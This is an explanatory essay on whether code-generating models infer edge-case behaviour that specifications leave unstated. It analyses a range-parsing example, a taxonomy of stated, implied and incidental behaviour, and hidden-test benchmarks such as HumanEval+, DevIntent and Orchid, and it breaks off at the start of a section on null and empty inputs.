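# Whether code-generating models infer edge-case behaviour that specifications leave unstated

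## What a specification leaves unsaid

Code-generating models are language models that write or repair programs from a description in ordinary language. A specification is any such description of what the code should do. It may be a ticket in a team's task tracker, a bug report, a chat prompt, or a docstring, which is a short note that programmers write inside a function, directly under its name.

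Most specifications are short. The Python documentation illustrates docstrings with a method called `voltage`, documented as "Get the current voltage." A reader learns what the method is for, but not which units it uses or what it returns when there is no reading. The missing reading is an edge case, an input or situation at or beyond the limits of ordinary use. Other examples are an empty list, a missing value (null), a negative size, or text in an alphabet the author did not have in mind. Code always does something in an edge case, even if it only crashes, so a model that writes the code determines what happens, whether or not it took the case into account. A competent programmer could sometimes work out what the author would have wanted, but in other cases only the author knows.

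A benchmark gives the model a specification, and researchers usually grade the model's code by running it on hidden tests, which the model does not see while it works. Every test needs an expected answer, and the source of that answer is called the oracle. The oracle can be a person, a written rule, a test suite, or a reference solution, an implementation that the benchmark's makers treat as correct. Many disputes about edge cases begin because a reference solution does something definite with an empty list even if its author never considered empty lists.

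### One ticket and five awkward inputs

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), a study of how models write tests, opens with a one-line ticket for a function to "parse a compact integer range". Text of the form a-b "expands to the inclusive list [a,...,b]", and a bare number n gives [n]. For example, "2-5" becomes [2, 3, 4, 5] and "7" becomes [7].

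Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study, wrote a short function called `parse_range`. It trims spaces from the ends of the text and splits the rest at the first hyphen. If there is no hyphen, it converts the text to a whole number with Python's built-in `int()` and returns a list containing only that number. Otherwise it converts the pieces before and after the hyphen. If the first number is larger than the second, the function raises a `ValueError`, Python's usual error for an unacceptable value. If not, it returns the list.

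This works on ordinary input. The table traces five inputs that are less ordinary.

| Input | What the function does | What else a reader could defend |
|---|---|---|
| "5-1" | Raises a `ValueError` with the message "start 5 > end 1" | An empty list, or [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] |
| "" (empty text) | Finds no hyphen; `int("")` raises a `ValueError` | An empty list |
| "1-2-3" | Splits into "1" and "2-3"; `int("2-3")` raises a `ValueError` | The same error with a clearer message |
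| "-3-5" | Splits into "" and "3-5"; `int("")` raises a `ValueError` | The nine integers from −3 to 5 |
| "1–5", typed with an en dash | Finds no hyphen; `int("1–5")` raises a `ValueError` | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] |

Whether any of these results is wrong depends on the standard. Haeri and Ghelichi wrote five rules for this task and kept them from the model that wrote the code. Two cover the ordinary cases. The other three require that a reversed range, a malformed range and an empty string each raise an error, and they do not specify which error or what message. The function does raise an error on "5-1", "" and "1-2-3", so on those inputs it satisfies the rules. (The study's final verdicts came from a hand-written test suite broader than the rules, so a draft could meet all five and still fail.)

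Haeri and Ghelichi make a narrower complaint about this function. On the empty string, on "1-2-3" and on "-3-5", they write, it crashes "with an opaque int() error" where a clear report of a malformed range would have been better. But the error from `int()` is a `ValueError`, the same kind that the function raises on purpose for "5-1", so a program that catches one will catch the other. Only the message differs. It reads "invalid literal for int() with base 10", followed by the offending text, as in an example in the Python bug tracker's *Review and document string format accepted in numeric data type constructors*. For "1-2-3" the message includes "2-3", which is a fair hint. For "-3-5" it shows an empty string, although the user typed four characters, and that would lead most people to look in the wrong place. It's reasonable to want this fixed, but the ticket doesn't require it.

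It is hard to judge what `parse_range` should do with "5-1". Haeri and Ghelichi's appendix includes another draft of the function, which returns an empty list for this input, and they count that as a bug. The ticket's wording partly supports them, because a list written [a,...,b] should begin with a and end with b, and an empty list does neither. But the countdown [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] would fit that wording best, since the word "ascending" occurs only in the hidden rules. Raising an error is sensible, because a reversed range is more often a mistake than intentional, but the ticket does not require it.

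The same draft turns "1-2-3" into [1, 2] because it splits the text at every hyphen and uses only the first two pieces. Few people would defend that result. Claude Opus 4.8's function at least stops, whereas this one passes bad data to whatever runs next.

Read literally, the ticket covers "-3-5", because it is about integers and −3 is an integer. This reading conflicts with both the function's behaviour and its critics' view. Haeri and Ghelichi group the input with the malformed ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 itself flagged negative numbers as an assumption it had not handled. The bare input "-3" is a clearer case, since the function should return [-3] according to the ticket but raises an error. An author who had page numbers in mind could reply that negative numbers were never in scope. That would be an input contract, a condition that inputs must meet for a function's output to be guaranteed.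 The ticket contains no such contract, so the reader has to guess whether one applies.

The hidden rules do not mention dashes. Microsoft's *En dashes*, a page of the company's style guide, prescribes the en dash for ranges of numbers, so a range pasted from a carefully edited document will probably contain one. The function rejects this input, though it is correct by that standard, and the error message displays what looks like a valid range. `int()` also accepts more than the ticket's writer probably realised. According to the Python documentation, it accepts surrounding spaces, single underscores between digits, and any Unicode decimal digit. A contributor to Python's bug tracker, shreevatsa (2015), gave the example of १२३४, in Devanagari digits, which `int()` reads as 1234. `parse_range` will therefore expand "१-५" correctly and refuse "1–5", probably without anyone having decided that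 it should.

### Stated, implied and incidental behaviour

A vocabulary for sorting these cases comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, which describes a system for re-checking code that has already passed a benchmark's tests. They write B(X) for the set of behaviours that a thing X pins down. Let T₀ be the benchmark's tests, P the prompt (the specification) and G the reference solution. In a well-formed task the three sets nest:

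B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

The tests check some of what the prompt requires. The reference solution does everything the prompt requires and a good deal more, because working code needs a definite behaviour even where the prompt doesn't specify one.

The required behaviours B(P) come from two places. Some the prompt sets out explicitly, Bₑ(P). Others follow from the prompt together with the documented behaviour of the surrounding code, Bᵢ(P). Everything that the reference solution does and the tests fail to check then falls into three parts, where the backslash means "except for":

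B(G) \ B(T₀) = [Bₑ(P) \ B(T₀)] ∪ [Bᵢ(P) \ B(T₀)] ∪ [B(G) \ B(P)]

Yao and colleagues call these parts stated, implied and incidental, and the names apply equally to behaviour that a test checks. A clause of the ticket specifies that "2-5" includes the 5, so that behaviour is stated. The ticket omits the rule that "1-2-3" must not silently become [1, 2], but a competent reader can infer it, so it is implied. If a reference solution for `parse_range` used the message "start 5 > end 1", that exact wording would be an incidental choice that the ticket does not require.

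A model's code must have the stated behaviour and need not copy the incidental behaviour. The arguments are about the implied part, because what a prompt implies depends on who is reading. Yao and colleagues therefore separate the implicit behaviour that the author intends, Bᵢᴬ(P), from the part of it that a reader can infer, Bᵢᴿ(P). What remains is the gap between them:

Δ(P) = Bᵢᴬ(P) \ Bᵢᴿ(P)

When the gap Δ(P) is not empty, the prompt is underspecified because it leaves open a behaviour that the author wants but a reader cannot be sure of. The reader cannot distinguish behaviour in Δ(P) from incidental behaviour.

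One example from Yao and colleagues comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks that engineers wrote from scratch. The task was to make log windows in Textual, a toolkit for building text interfaces, keep the user's place after the user scrolled away from the newest entries. The prompt introduced a flag named `is_following_end` but never defined it. The flag could be true whenever the view is at the end of the log, or only when automatic scrolling is also on. The two readings differ only when automatic scrolling is off, a case the prompt does not cover. The reference solution followed the narrower reading, while all 30 attempts that Yao and colleagues audited followed the broader one. Their audit as a whole drew on Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They blame the prompt and note that one more sentence would have fixed it.

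Nobody can directly observe what a reader can infer, so Yao and colleagues use the models as a proxy for readers. If more than half of the models with passing solutions skip an unstated requirement, the researchers class it as ambiguous and do not count its omission against the code. They acknowledge that a model may recognise a requirement and still skip it, and that models may share a misreading. Shared misreadings are a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether models infer what people would, because a requirement that every human programmer would see but most models would miss would be classed as a flaw in the prompt.

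The nesting is also an assumption, and the `parse_range` ticket may not satisfy it. If a reader cannot tell from the ticket that "5-1" should raise an error, then a hidden test for that error checks something outside B(P), and the first inclusion fails. Yao and colleagues set such tasks aside because, they argue, the task itself should be repaired.

### Why authors leave things out

People normally leave out the obvious when they communicate, so the gaps in tickets are not simply the fault of those who write them. The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the best-known account of this habit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers that she has to work. Alan understands that she will miss the party, though she has not said so. Grice explained such inferences by a set of maxims that cooperative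 speakers follow. The same encyclopedia's *Paul Grice* states the maxim of quantity as two instructions, to be as informative as the conversation requires and to be no more informative than that.

The second half explains why the ticket is only one line long. If its author also spelled out that the list must contain whole numbers, each appearing once, and that the function must not delete any files, the additions would waste the reader's time and hide the line that matters. Yao and colleagues draw the same connection, writing that task authors omit what they expect any reader to infer, much as customers never ask for the features they take for granted.

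The maxim is better for explaining why a speaker left something unsaid than for working out what it was. Critics of Grice have made this point for decades, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on implicature sets out their case. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, on the reasoning that a speaker who knew they all did would have said so. The same reasoning would show that the speaker means to deny that several athletes smoke, but hardly anyone who says the sentence means that.

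The ticket's silence about "5-1" is also ambiguous evidence. One reader may think that an author who wanted special treatment for reversed ranges would have asked for it, so whatever the general rule produces is fine. Another may think that the need to reject a reversed range is too obvious to mention. Both are applying Grice's maxim of quantity correctly. Choosing between these readings requires knowledge from outside the ticket, such as how neighbouring functions treat bad input and who will call this one. Grice counted background knowledge among the things a hearer relies on, but a model given only the ticket has only general background knowledge.

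### What a model can do about a gap

When a model writes code for a case that the specification does not cover, the behaviour it implements is its default. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines a stricter notion, the implicit assumption, as a proposition that meets three conditions: the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but lead to meaningfully different code. Wu counts code as meaningfully different if its observable behaviour differs on at least one input that the prompt does not exclude.

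Wu's short example is a prompt to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved it in seven lines, in which Wu counts four assumptions. The function returns the positions of the numbers rather than the numbers themselves. It stops at the first matching pair. If no pair exists, it returns an empty list rather than returning `None` or raising an error. It also uses extra memory for a lookup table to save time. This last assumption fits the definition badly unless running time counts as observable behaviour, since a slower method could return identical answers on every input.

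The third part of the definition matters most, and it depends on what "satisfy the prompt" means. If it means meeting the prompt's literal words, then even refusing "1-2-3" is an assumption, because nothing in the ticket rules out returning [1, 2]. If it means meeting everything a competent reader would infer, returning [1, 2] no longer satisfies the prompt, and the remaining assumptions are choices that belong to the author. Raising an error for "5-1" is an assumption on either reading.

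A model facing such a choice can pick an answer silently, pick one and say so, or ask. A silent guess causes no trouble until it turns out to be wrong, and then the author may find out from a user. Asking reveals what the author actually intended but interrupts them, and a dozen questions about a one-line ticket would defeat the purpose of writing one line. Wu prefers that the model state its assumptions. Unlike a question asked beforehand, which is about what might matter, a list of assumptions reports what the code already does. The author can correct the list item by item, though somebody still has to read it.

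Claude Opus 4.8 did some of this with the range ticket when it flagged the negative numbers. Haeri and Ghelichi mention no such note about "5-1", and only someone who reads the code can see how the model chose to handle it.

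## Measuring unstated behaviour with hidden tests

### How hidden tests grade a function

The best-known benchmark for single functions is HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has 164 hand-written Python problems. For each problem, the model receives a function's name, arguments and docstring, and writes the body. According to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a solution counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test for that problem.

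The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. Researchers draw n samples per problem, count the number c that are correct, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average over all problems. If two of five samples are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For the same samples pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, because only one of the ten possible trios contains no correct sample.

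The measurement depends on which inputs the tests use. A function that goes wrong only on an empty list will score as correct if no test contains an empty list. This is a false pass, meaning the code passes the grading tests but violates a requirement. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, counted an average of 9.6 tests per HumanEval problem. Four problems have more than 100 randomly generated tests each, and the average without those tests is 7.3.

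The task in HumanEval/58 is to return the sorted unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's function found the common elements and sorted them, but then converted the sorted list to a set, a Python data type that does not keep its contents in order. The function still passed HumanEval's tests because they expected answers such as [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and Python's sets happen to store small runs like these in ascending order. Given [6, 8, 1] as both lists, it returns [8, 1, 6] in standard Python. The docstring specified sorted output, so this is a failure of stated behaviour that a thin test suite missed.

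### What EvalPlus added and what it left out

Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus to find inputs like [6, 8, 1] automatically. For each problem, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing tests, and asked it for difficult inputs. This gave about 30 seed inputs per problem. A second program generated up to 1,000 more by altering the seeds. It changed a number by one, removed or repeated an item in a list, or cut or duplicated part of a string. The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem.

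Each new input also needs an expected answer, which EvalPlus gets by running the reference solution. Because the tests depend on these solutions, Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and found defects in 18 of the originals. Five of those mishandled edge cases such as an empty list or string. Another, for HumanEval/124, was supposed to check whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject every date on the 31st, such as 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's own tests exposed the error.

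Scores fell on the larger benchmark for nearly all of the 26 models that Liu and colleagues tested. On a single attempt, ChatGPT went from 73.2% to 63.4% and GPT-4 from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means that about one in seven of the GPT-4 solutions that had counted as correct were wrong. The hardest tasks included those that needed complete coverage of the possible inputs, such as a test for prime numbers that also handles negative numbers. These models are long out of date, but the results still show that a smaller test suite can count wrong solutions as correct.

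Mutating inputs also produces some that make no sense for the function. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input contracts, which are checks such as `assert n > 0`, for 83 of the 164 problems and discarded every generated input that broke one. If the reference solution crashes on a negative size and the model's code returns zero, neither has been shown to be wrong, because the expected behaviour was never specified.

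HumanEval+ covers only part of what programmers mean by edge cases. It can test an empty list where that is a valid input, but it doesn't grade a null passed to a function that expects a list, so code that checks for null and code that crashes on it get the same score. Many of the contracts that define valid input are themselves unstated, since docstrings often fail to specify which inputs are allowed. Models seem fairly good at inferring these limits. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), language models, including OpenAI's, wrote formal contracts from HumanEval+ descriptions and were effective at capturing the assumptions about input.

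Neither version of the benchmark now leaves much room for improvement. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, ran six models on the original HumanEval. Claude Sonnet 4 failed two of the 164 problems, GPT-4o failed 25, and at least one model solved every problem except one. On HumanEval+, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 96.95% of problems at least once in five attempts and 88.41% on all five. It therefore never solved five problems and solved fourteen only some of the time. GPT-6 Astra did best among the OpenAI models in that comparison.

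*MHPP*, a set of 210 harder Python problems by Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024), includes 30 "Cornercase" problems that each require attention to more than one implicit boundary condition. The problem writers were told to make every description clear enough for a person to code from without asking questions, so a reader should be able to infer the boundary conditions. GPT-4o passed 45.4% of the Cornercase problems on a single attempt, compared with 51.1% of the whole set and 91.0% of HumanEval. It scored lower (36.3%) on problems that reward a clever shortcut, so edge cases were not its main weakness.

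Unclear prompts are also a problem in harder benchmarks. Sharifloo and colleagues found 76 tasks that all six of their models failed in the hard part of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use external libraries. They saw mishandled edge cases in 27 of these, but they also blame many of the failures on vague prompts with strict tests. In one task that involved scanning a range of network addresses, Claude Sonnet 4 failed because it skipped the first and last addresses, which networks reserve for special purposes. Skipping them is standard practice among network programmers. Llama-3.3-70B, the weakest of the six on HumanEval, scanned every address and passed.

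### DevIntent: removing a requirement and testing for it anyway

Ordinary benchmarks mix stated and unstated requirements in one score. A few newer ones are meant to isolate the unstated requirements. They are built by deleting part of a full description and keeping the test for that part.

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured unstated behaviour using 49 problems from HumanEval+. For each problem they wrote a full prompt that spelled out every constraint, then removed constraints by hand to get a shorter one, aiming to leave it incomplete but not misleading. Each problem has one test, C1, for what the short prompt still asks for, and one to three more, C2 to C4, for what it no longer mentions.

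Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions per problem from the short prompt, 245 per model. According to the paper's main text, the models also received C1, but the prompt template in the appendix has no place for a test. The results suggest that the models did not receive C1. All ten solutions to one problem, HumanEval/112, failed it, which would be strange if the models had seen it.

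The score is the Intent Violation Rate, or IVR. For one problem it is

IVR = (solutions that pass C1 but fail at least one hidden test) / (solutions that pass C1)

Solutions that fail C1 drop out. On HumanEval/12, for example, all five of Sonnet 4.6's solutions passed C1 and two of them failed a hidden test, so the IVR is 2/5 = 0.40. The headline figure is the average over all problems with at least one solution that passed C1. For Sonnet 4.6 there were 47 such problems. In 25 of them every passing solution violated a hidden constraint, in 20 none did, and the other two scored 0.40 and 0.20:

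(25 × 1 + 20 × 0 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 47 = 25.6 / 47 = 54.5%

GPT-4.1 had 46 usable problems. The same sum gives 29.2 / 46, or 63.5%.

Most solutions passed the stated tests (94.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 92.7% for GPT-4.1). All 14 of Sonnet 4.6's failures came from three problems, and all 18 of GPT-4.1's came from five. The failures therefore look more like the result of mismatches between prompt and test than of weak programming.

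These rates are not a safe basis for ranking the two models. Haing and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 40.4% to 68.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and 50.0% to 76.5% for GPT-4.1. Part of the gap also arises because different problems dropped out for each model. On the 45 problems that count for both, the rates are 56.9% for Sonnet 4.6 and 62.7% for GPT-4.1.

What stands out is how rarely a problem landed in the middle. Sonnet 4.6 scored exactly 0 or 1 on 45 of its 47 problems, and GPT-4.1 on 42 of its 46. Haing and colleagues conclude that the violations are systematic and cannot be put down to chance variation between samples. Their tables support an even stronger statement. On all 25 problems where every passing solution from Sonnet 4.6 broke a hidden constraint, every passing solution from GPT-4.1 did so too. On another 15 problems neither model broke one at all. Only five of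 the 45 shared problems fall outside this pattern, so the result depended far more on what the researchers had removed from the prompt than on which model was reading it. (Why repeated samples settle on one reading is a question about how models choose defaults.)

### Whether a violation is a failure to infer

Haing and colleagues describe the IVR as a measure of how often code violates the developer's intent. It also measures failure to infer that intent only if someone could have inferred it from the short prompt. They print four of the 49 prompt pairs, so readers can check this from the paper for only those four.

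| Problem | What the short prompt asks for | What the hidden test requires | Passing solutions that violated it, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval/34 | The unique elements in a list | Ascending order | All |
| HumanEval/88 | A sorted copy of a list of non-negative integers | Descending order if the first and last elements have an even sum | All |
| HumanEval/161 | Each letter's case swapped, with other characters unchanged | The string reversed if it contains no letters | All |
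| HumanEval/25 | The prime factors of an integer | Ascending order | None |

HumanEval/161 is the clearest case of a hidden test that requires an answer even a careful reader couldn't infer from the prompt. Under the short prompt, non-letter characters stay as they are, so the natural answer for "1234" is "1234". The hidden test requires "4321", and a model that returned it would almost certainly be remembering the original problem. Failing the code for returning "1234" is a false failure, the opposite of a false pass, because the code meets the specification it was given but fails the grading tests. HumanEval/88 is similar, since nobody who reads a request for a sorted list would think to check whether the sum of the list's first and last elements is even.

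The unstated sort order in HumanEval/34 is more debatable. Sorted output is sensible, and the `unique` function in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, returns sorted results. The original benchmark also calls this function `unique`, but Haing and colleagues' template renames every function `solution`, which removes that hint. Keeping the elements in order of first appearance is at least as natural a reading of the short prompt, and it preserves information that sorting discards. A programmer who received this request from a colleague could defend either choice, but couldn't know which one the colleague wanted.

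Even the stated test for this problem depends on order. Its input is [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6], and the output must be exactly [-2, 4, 6]. The input is in ascending order, so a sorted answer and an answer in order of first appearance both pass. Code that converts the list to a set may return the same three numbers in a different order and fail, although the prompt doesn't mention order. That may be why two of GPT-4.1's five solutions failed C1 here.

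A score of 0 is also hard to interpret. HumanEval/25 has the same hidden requirement as HumanEval/34, ascending order, and every solution from both models met it. But Haing and colleagues point out that the standard way to factorise a number produces its factors in ascending order anyway. The code would therefore have passed whether or not the model had inferred what the author wanted. This evidence suggests that the IVR measures how often a model's default happens to match a constraint that the benchmark's makers deleted.

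Haing and colleagues audited their tests and ran the reference solutions against them. They found and corrected problems in 11 of the 49 items, after which every reference solution passed every test. This confirms, as they say, that correct code can satisfy the hidden tests. But the reference solutions were written from the full description, so their passing doesn't show whether someone with only the short prompt would have known what behaviour the tests required.

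The paper doesn't give enough information to settle the matter for most of the benchmark. One further problem, HumanEval/163, suggests that unguessable requirements also occur outside the printed examples. Both models scored 1 on it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) reproduces the original docstring, which asks for "the even digits between a and b, in ascending order" and includes an example that gives an empty list for 10 and 14. "Digits" there means single digits, so 10, 12 and 14 don't count. Many people would miss that even with the whole docstring, and they would have very little to infer it from if the shortened prompt left out the example.

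The paper therefore cannot separate failed inference from missing information, and it supports only an upper limit on failed inference. If the violations in HumanEval/34, 88 and 161 reflect choices that only the author could know, failed inference could explain at most 22.6 of the 47 problems' worth of violations for Sonnet 4.6 (48%) and 26.2 of 46 for GPT-4.1 (57%). The lower limit for both is zero. The majority rule that Yao and colleagues use would put the true figure near the bottom of that range, because it would treat all 25 problems where both models always went wrong as faults in the prompt, but two models are very few for a majority vote.

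One could test this directly by giving the short prompts to experienced programmers. If most of them respected a constraint, it would count as implied, and a model that ignored it would have failed to infer it. Haing and colleagues had only one person write the prompts and decide their intent, so they call the IVR a relative diagnostic. They also warn that both models may have seen HumanEval in training. Memorization of the original problems would tend to lower the violation rate, since a model that had memorized HumanEval/34 would be more likely to sort.

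*Relic* (2026), another benchmark paper, sets out the rule that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a specification requires a program to accept valid JSON, a hidden test can fairly use any valid JSON input, but it can't fairly require the program to also accept YAML, a different data format. DevIntent deliberately breaks this rule because missing requirements are its subject.

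*ICAE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of interactive software projects, goes further and hides up to three constraints chosen for being "the most unguessable", such as deliberate typos and obscure constants. Each constraint has trigger keywords and a precise answer, which an agent can get by asking the right question. An agent that gets a constant wrong therefore probably failed to ask. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 had nobody to ask in DevIntent, so a wrong guess about HumanEval/161 is not evidence that they lack a particular skill.

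### Incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory prompts

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of flaw in prompts. An incomplete prompt leaves out something needed for the solution, an ambiguous prompt has more than one meaning, and a contradictory prompt makes conflicting demands. Only incompleteness corresponds closely to the unstated edge cases in a ticket.

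They had GPT-4 rewrite the problems in HumanEval and in MBPP, a collection of 974 short crowd-sourced Python problems, once for each kind of flaw. Five researchers then reviewed the rewrites. They judged 85% to be natural and 93% to contain the intended flaw, and the team revised the rest by hand. Seven models wrote code from the original and rewritten prompts, and the original tests graded all of it. These are the HumanEval results for GPT-4 and the three largest open models, as the percentage of problems solved on one attempt:

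| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 71.3 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 9.1 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.0 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 4.9 |

The scores in the last column collapse mostly because of how the code is graded. HumanEval/23 asks for the length of a string. The contradictory version wants that length "in string format", but the original tests still expect a number. Another contradictory version asks for strings to be joined and returned as an integer. Code fails if it follows such an instruction and may pass if it ignores it. GPT-4's score of 6.7% is therefore very weak evidence about whether it understood the problem descriptions.

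Some of the incomplete prompts omit details that a programmer could infer, but others omit details that the tests depend on. The rewrite of HumanEval/23 drops the examples and data types but still asks for the length of a string, which any programmer could write. HumanEval/16 asks for the number of distinct characters in a string, and its rewrite drops the words "regardless of case". The tests require 3 for "xyzXYZ", but a reader of the shortened prompt would reasonably answer 6. The omissions in MBPP can be more drastic. For example, a request for the n smallest items in a dataset became "get items from a dataset". GPT-4's score on MBPP fell from 38.6% to 10.4% with incomplete prompts, a larger drop than with ambiguous ones (15.6%), and it probably couldn't have avoided much of that drop.

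Many of the failures were probably unrelated to edge cases. Larbi and colleagues collected 3,114 error messages from code generated by their largest models across all prompt versions, and 2,573 were `TypeError`s. Python raises a `TypeError` when, for instance, a function receives the wrong number of arguments or a value of the wrong type. Some of the rewritten prompts lacked the line that specifies a function's arguments, so the model had to guess how the tests would call its code.

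Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, ran a more careful version of this experiment. Their benchmark, Orchid, contains 1,304 tasks from HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, each rewritten in four ways. The lexical version makes a word ambiguous, the syntactic version makes the grammar ambiguous, and the semantic version makes a whole phrase ambiguous. The fourth version, which they call vagueness, omits a necessary detail and most closely matches an incomplete prompt. They count a requirement as ambiguous only if two plausible interpretations give different outputs on at least one input.

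DeepSeek-V3 produced the rewrites, and people individually checked 1,312 of them, including all those based on HumanEval+. A rewrite passed only if the original behaviour remained a plausible reading. DevIntent and *When Prompts Go Wrong* have no such condition. This condition is important for studying inference because it should remove cases like the reversed string.

On the HumanEval+ tasks, vague prompts lowered GPT-4's score by 12.6 percentage points, from 72.7%. In Larbi and colleagues' study, GPT-4 started from nearly the same score on the same 164 problems and lost 28.7 points when the prompts were incomplete. The two studies used different tests and rewrote the prompts differently, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that much of the larger drop came from details that nobody could have recovered. Vague prompts lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 11.5 points, Qwen-2.5-Coder's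 by 9.2, Claude 3.5's by 8.8, CodeLlama's by 7.1 and DeepSeek-R1's by 4.4. These models date from 2023 to January 2025, and neither study tested a recent one.

Vagueness lowered scores on these tasks more than any of the other three kinds of ambiguity for every model except Claude 3.5, which lost 31.1 points to syntactic ambiguity. The other five models lost only 1.6 to 3.8 points on the syntactic rewrites. This may be because a reader can still work out the requirement from the wording. For example, Orchid's syntactic version of HumanEval/34 reads "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it". It is meant to be ambiguous about whether "it" means the sorted list or the original, but most readers would assume the sorted list, since there would otherwise be no reason to sort. The wording still contains the requirement that DevIntent removed.

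The curators applied the condition about plausible readings generously in at least one case. Orchid's vague version of HumanEval/131 asks for the product of a number's digits, whereas the original asks for the product of only the odd digits. For 3526, the obvious answer is 180 and the intended answer is 15. The curators still accepted "only the odd digits" as a plausible interpretation.

The results on the BigCodeBench tasks are harder to interpret. In the hand-checked part, vagueness lowered most models' scores by less than four points, but it lowered GPT-4's by about 29. GPT-4's score fell by about the same amount with each of the other three kinds of ambiguity. Yang and colleagues treat this as a sign that strong models can be fragile when requirements are unclear. But a drop that barely varies with the kind of ambiguity could also come from something all the rewritten prompts shared,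 such as their format, so the result is weak evidence of fragility.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often two solutions sampled from the same model for the same task gave different test results. When the HumanEval+ prompts were made ambiguous, the share of conflicting pairs rose from 14.1% to 28.3% for GPT-4 and from 6.8% to 17.5% for DeepSeek-V3. This seems at odds with DevIntent, where all of a model's solutions nearly always met the hidden constraints or nearly always broke them. The two studies used different models and different kinds of prompts. Orchid's rewritten prompts are meant to have two plausible readings, and samples can split between them. When Haing and colleagues deleted the rule about strings without letters, the remaining prompt had one obvious reading, and every sample followed it.

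In both studies, models did poorly when asked directly whether a prompt was unclear. Larbi and colleagues used a correlation score to measure how well models told clear descriptions from flawed ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best models reached 0.47 on HumanEval. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 flagged 98.8% of the vague HumanEval+ prompts, but it also flagged nearly all the clear ones, so only about half of the prompts it flagged were ambiguous.

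These results almost never cover invalid input, such as a null value or a string where the function expects a number. Yang and colleagues grade their HumanEval+ tasks with the EvalPlus tests, and DevIntent's reference solutions also come from EvalPlus.

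## Null, empty, invalid and Unicode inputs

### What null and empty values could mean

Null, which Python calls `None`, marks a missing value, whereas an empty list or string is an ordinary value that contains nothing. For example, an empty list of orders means the customer has bought nothing, but a null may mean that nobody has looked the orders up yet.

*Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample prompt for a Java method called `trimArrayElements`. Its description reads "Trim each element in the given string array and return the resulting array." (Trimming a string removes the spaces at both ends.) An empty array has nothing to trim, so the result is another empty array. The description doesn't mention null, which a programmer could defensibly handle in at least four ways.

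| Response to a null array | Result | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an error | A `NullPointerException`, which Java raises anyway if the code has no check | The type excludes null, or nearby methods reject it |
| Return null | Null | Nearby methods pass null through unchanged |
| Return an empty result | An array of length zero | Callers loop over the result without checking it |
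| Treat null as empty | Whatever the method does with an empty array | The data source uses null to mean "no entries" |

Treating null as an empty list and returning an empty result have the same effect here, but they don't always. For example, a function that writes a list of orders to a spreadsheet produces a sheet with column headings and no rows if it treats null as an empty list, but a blank file if it returns an empty result.

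Types are often the best evidence of whether a function's author expected null. In Kotlin, a parameter of type `String` cannot hold null but one of type `String?` can, so an author who adds the question mark expects null. Python authors can make the same distinction by writing `list[str]` or `list[str] | None`, although Python doesn't enforce it at runtime. Java's `String[]` always permits null, so the signature of `trimArrayElements` doesn't show whether its author expected it. A nullable parameter type establishes that null is legal input, but not what the function should return for it. A return type that excludes null would eliminate the second row of the table.

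If the types don't help, a reader can look at nearby code and the conventions of the language. If every other method in a class returns null when given null, that is a strong reason for a new method to do the same. In Go, looping over a nil slice (a null list) works as if it were empty, so treating null as empty is normal. In Python, looping over `None` raises a `TypeError`, and many Python programmers would not add code to prevent it.

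The operation often determines the result for an empty input. The sum of no numbers is 0, and filtering an empty list gives an empty list. But an empty list has no largest number or average, so someone has to decide what a function that computes either should do. Python's `max([])` raises an error, while JavaScript's `Math.max()` returns negative infinity. Convention can also override the arithmetic, as in SQL, which returns null for the sum of no rows.

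Code can also go wrong by treating null and empty values alike. In Python, the test `if not discount:` succeeds when `discount` is either `None` or 0. A function that uses this test to apply a standard 10% discount when the caller gives none will also apply it when the caller asks for 0%. *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs in software repositories, classifies this mistake as a "truthiness test instead of presence test". Another category covers code that fails on a boundary value such as an empty collection, zero or null, but only where the value is legal input. Whether a crash on null is a bug therefore depends on whether the code's author meant to allow null.

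### One test that fits null, empty and blank

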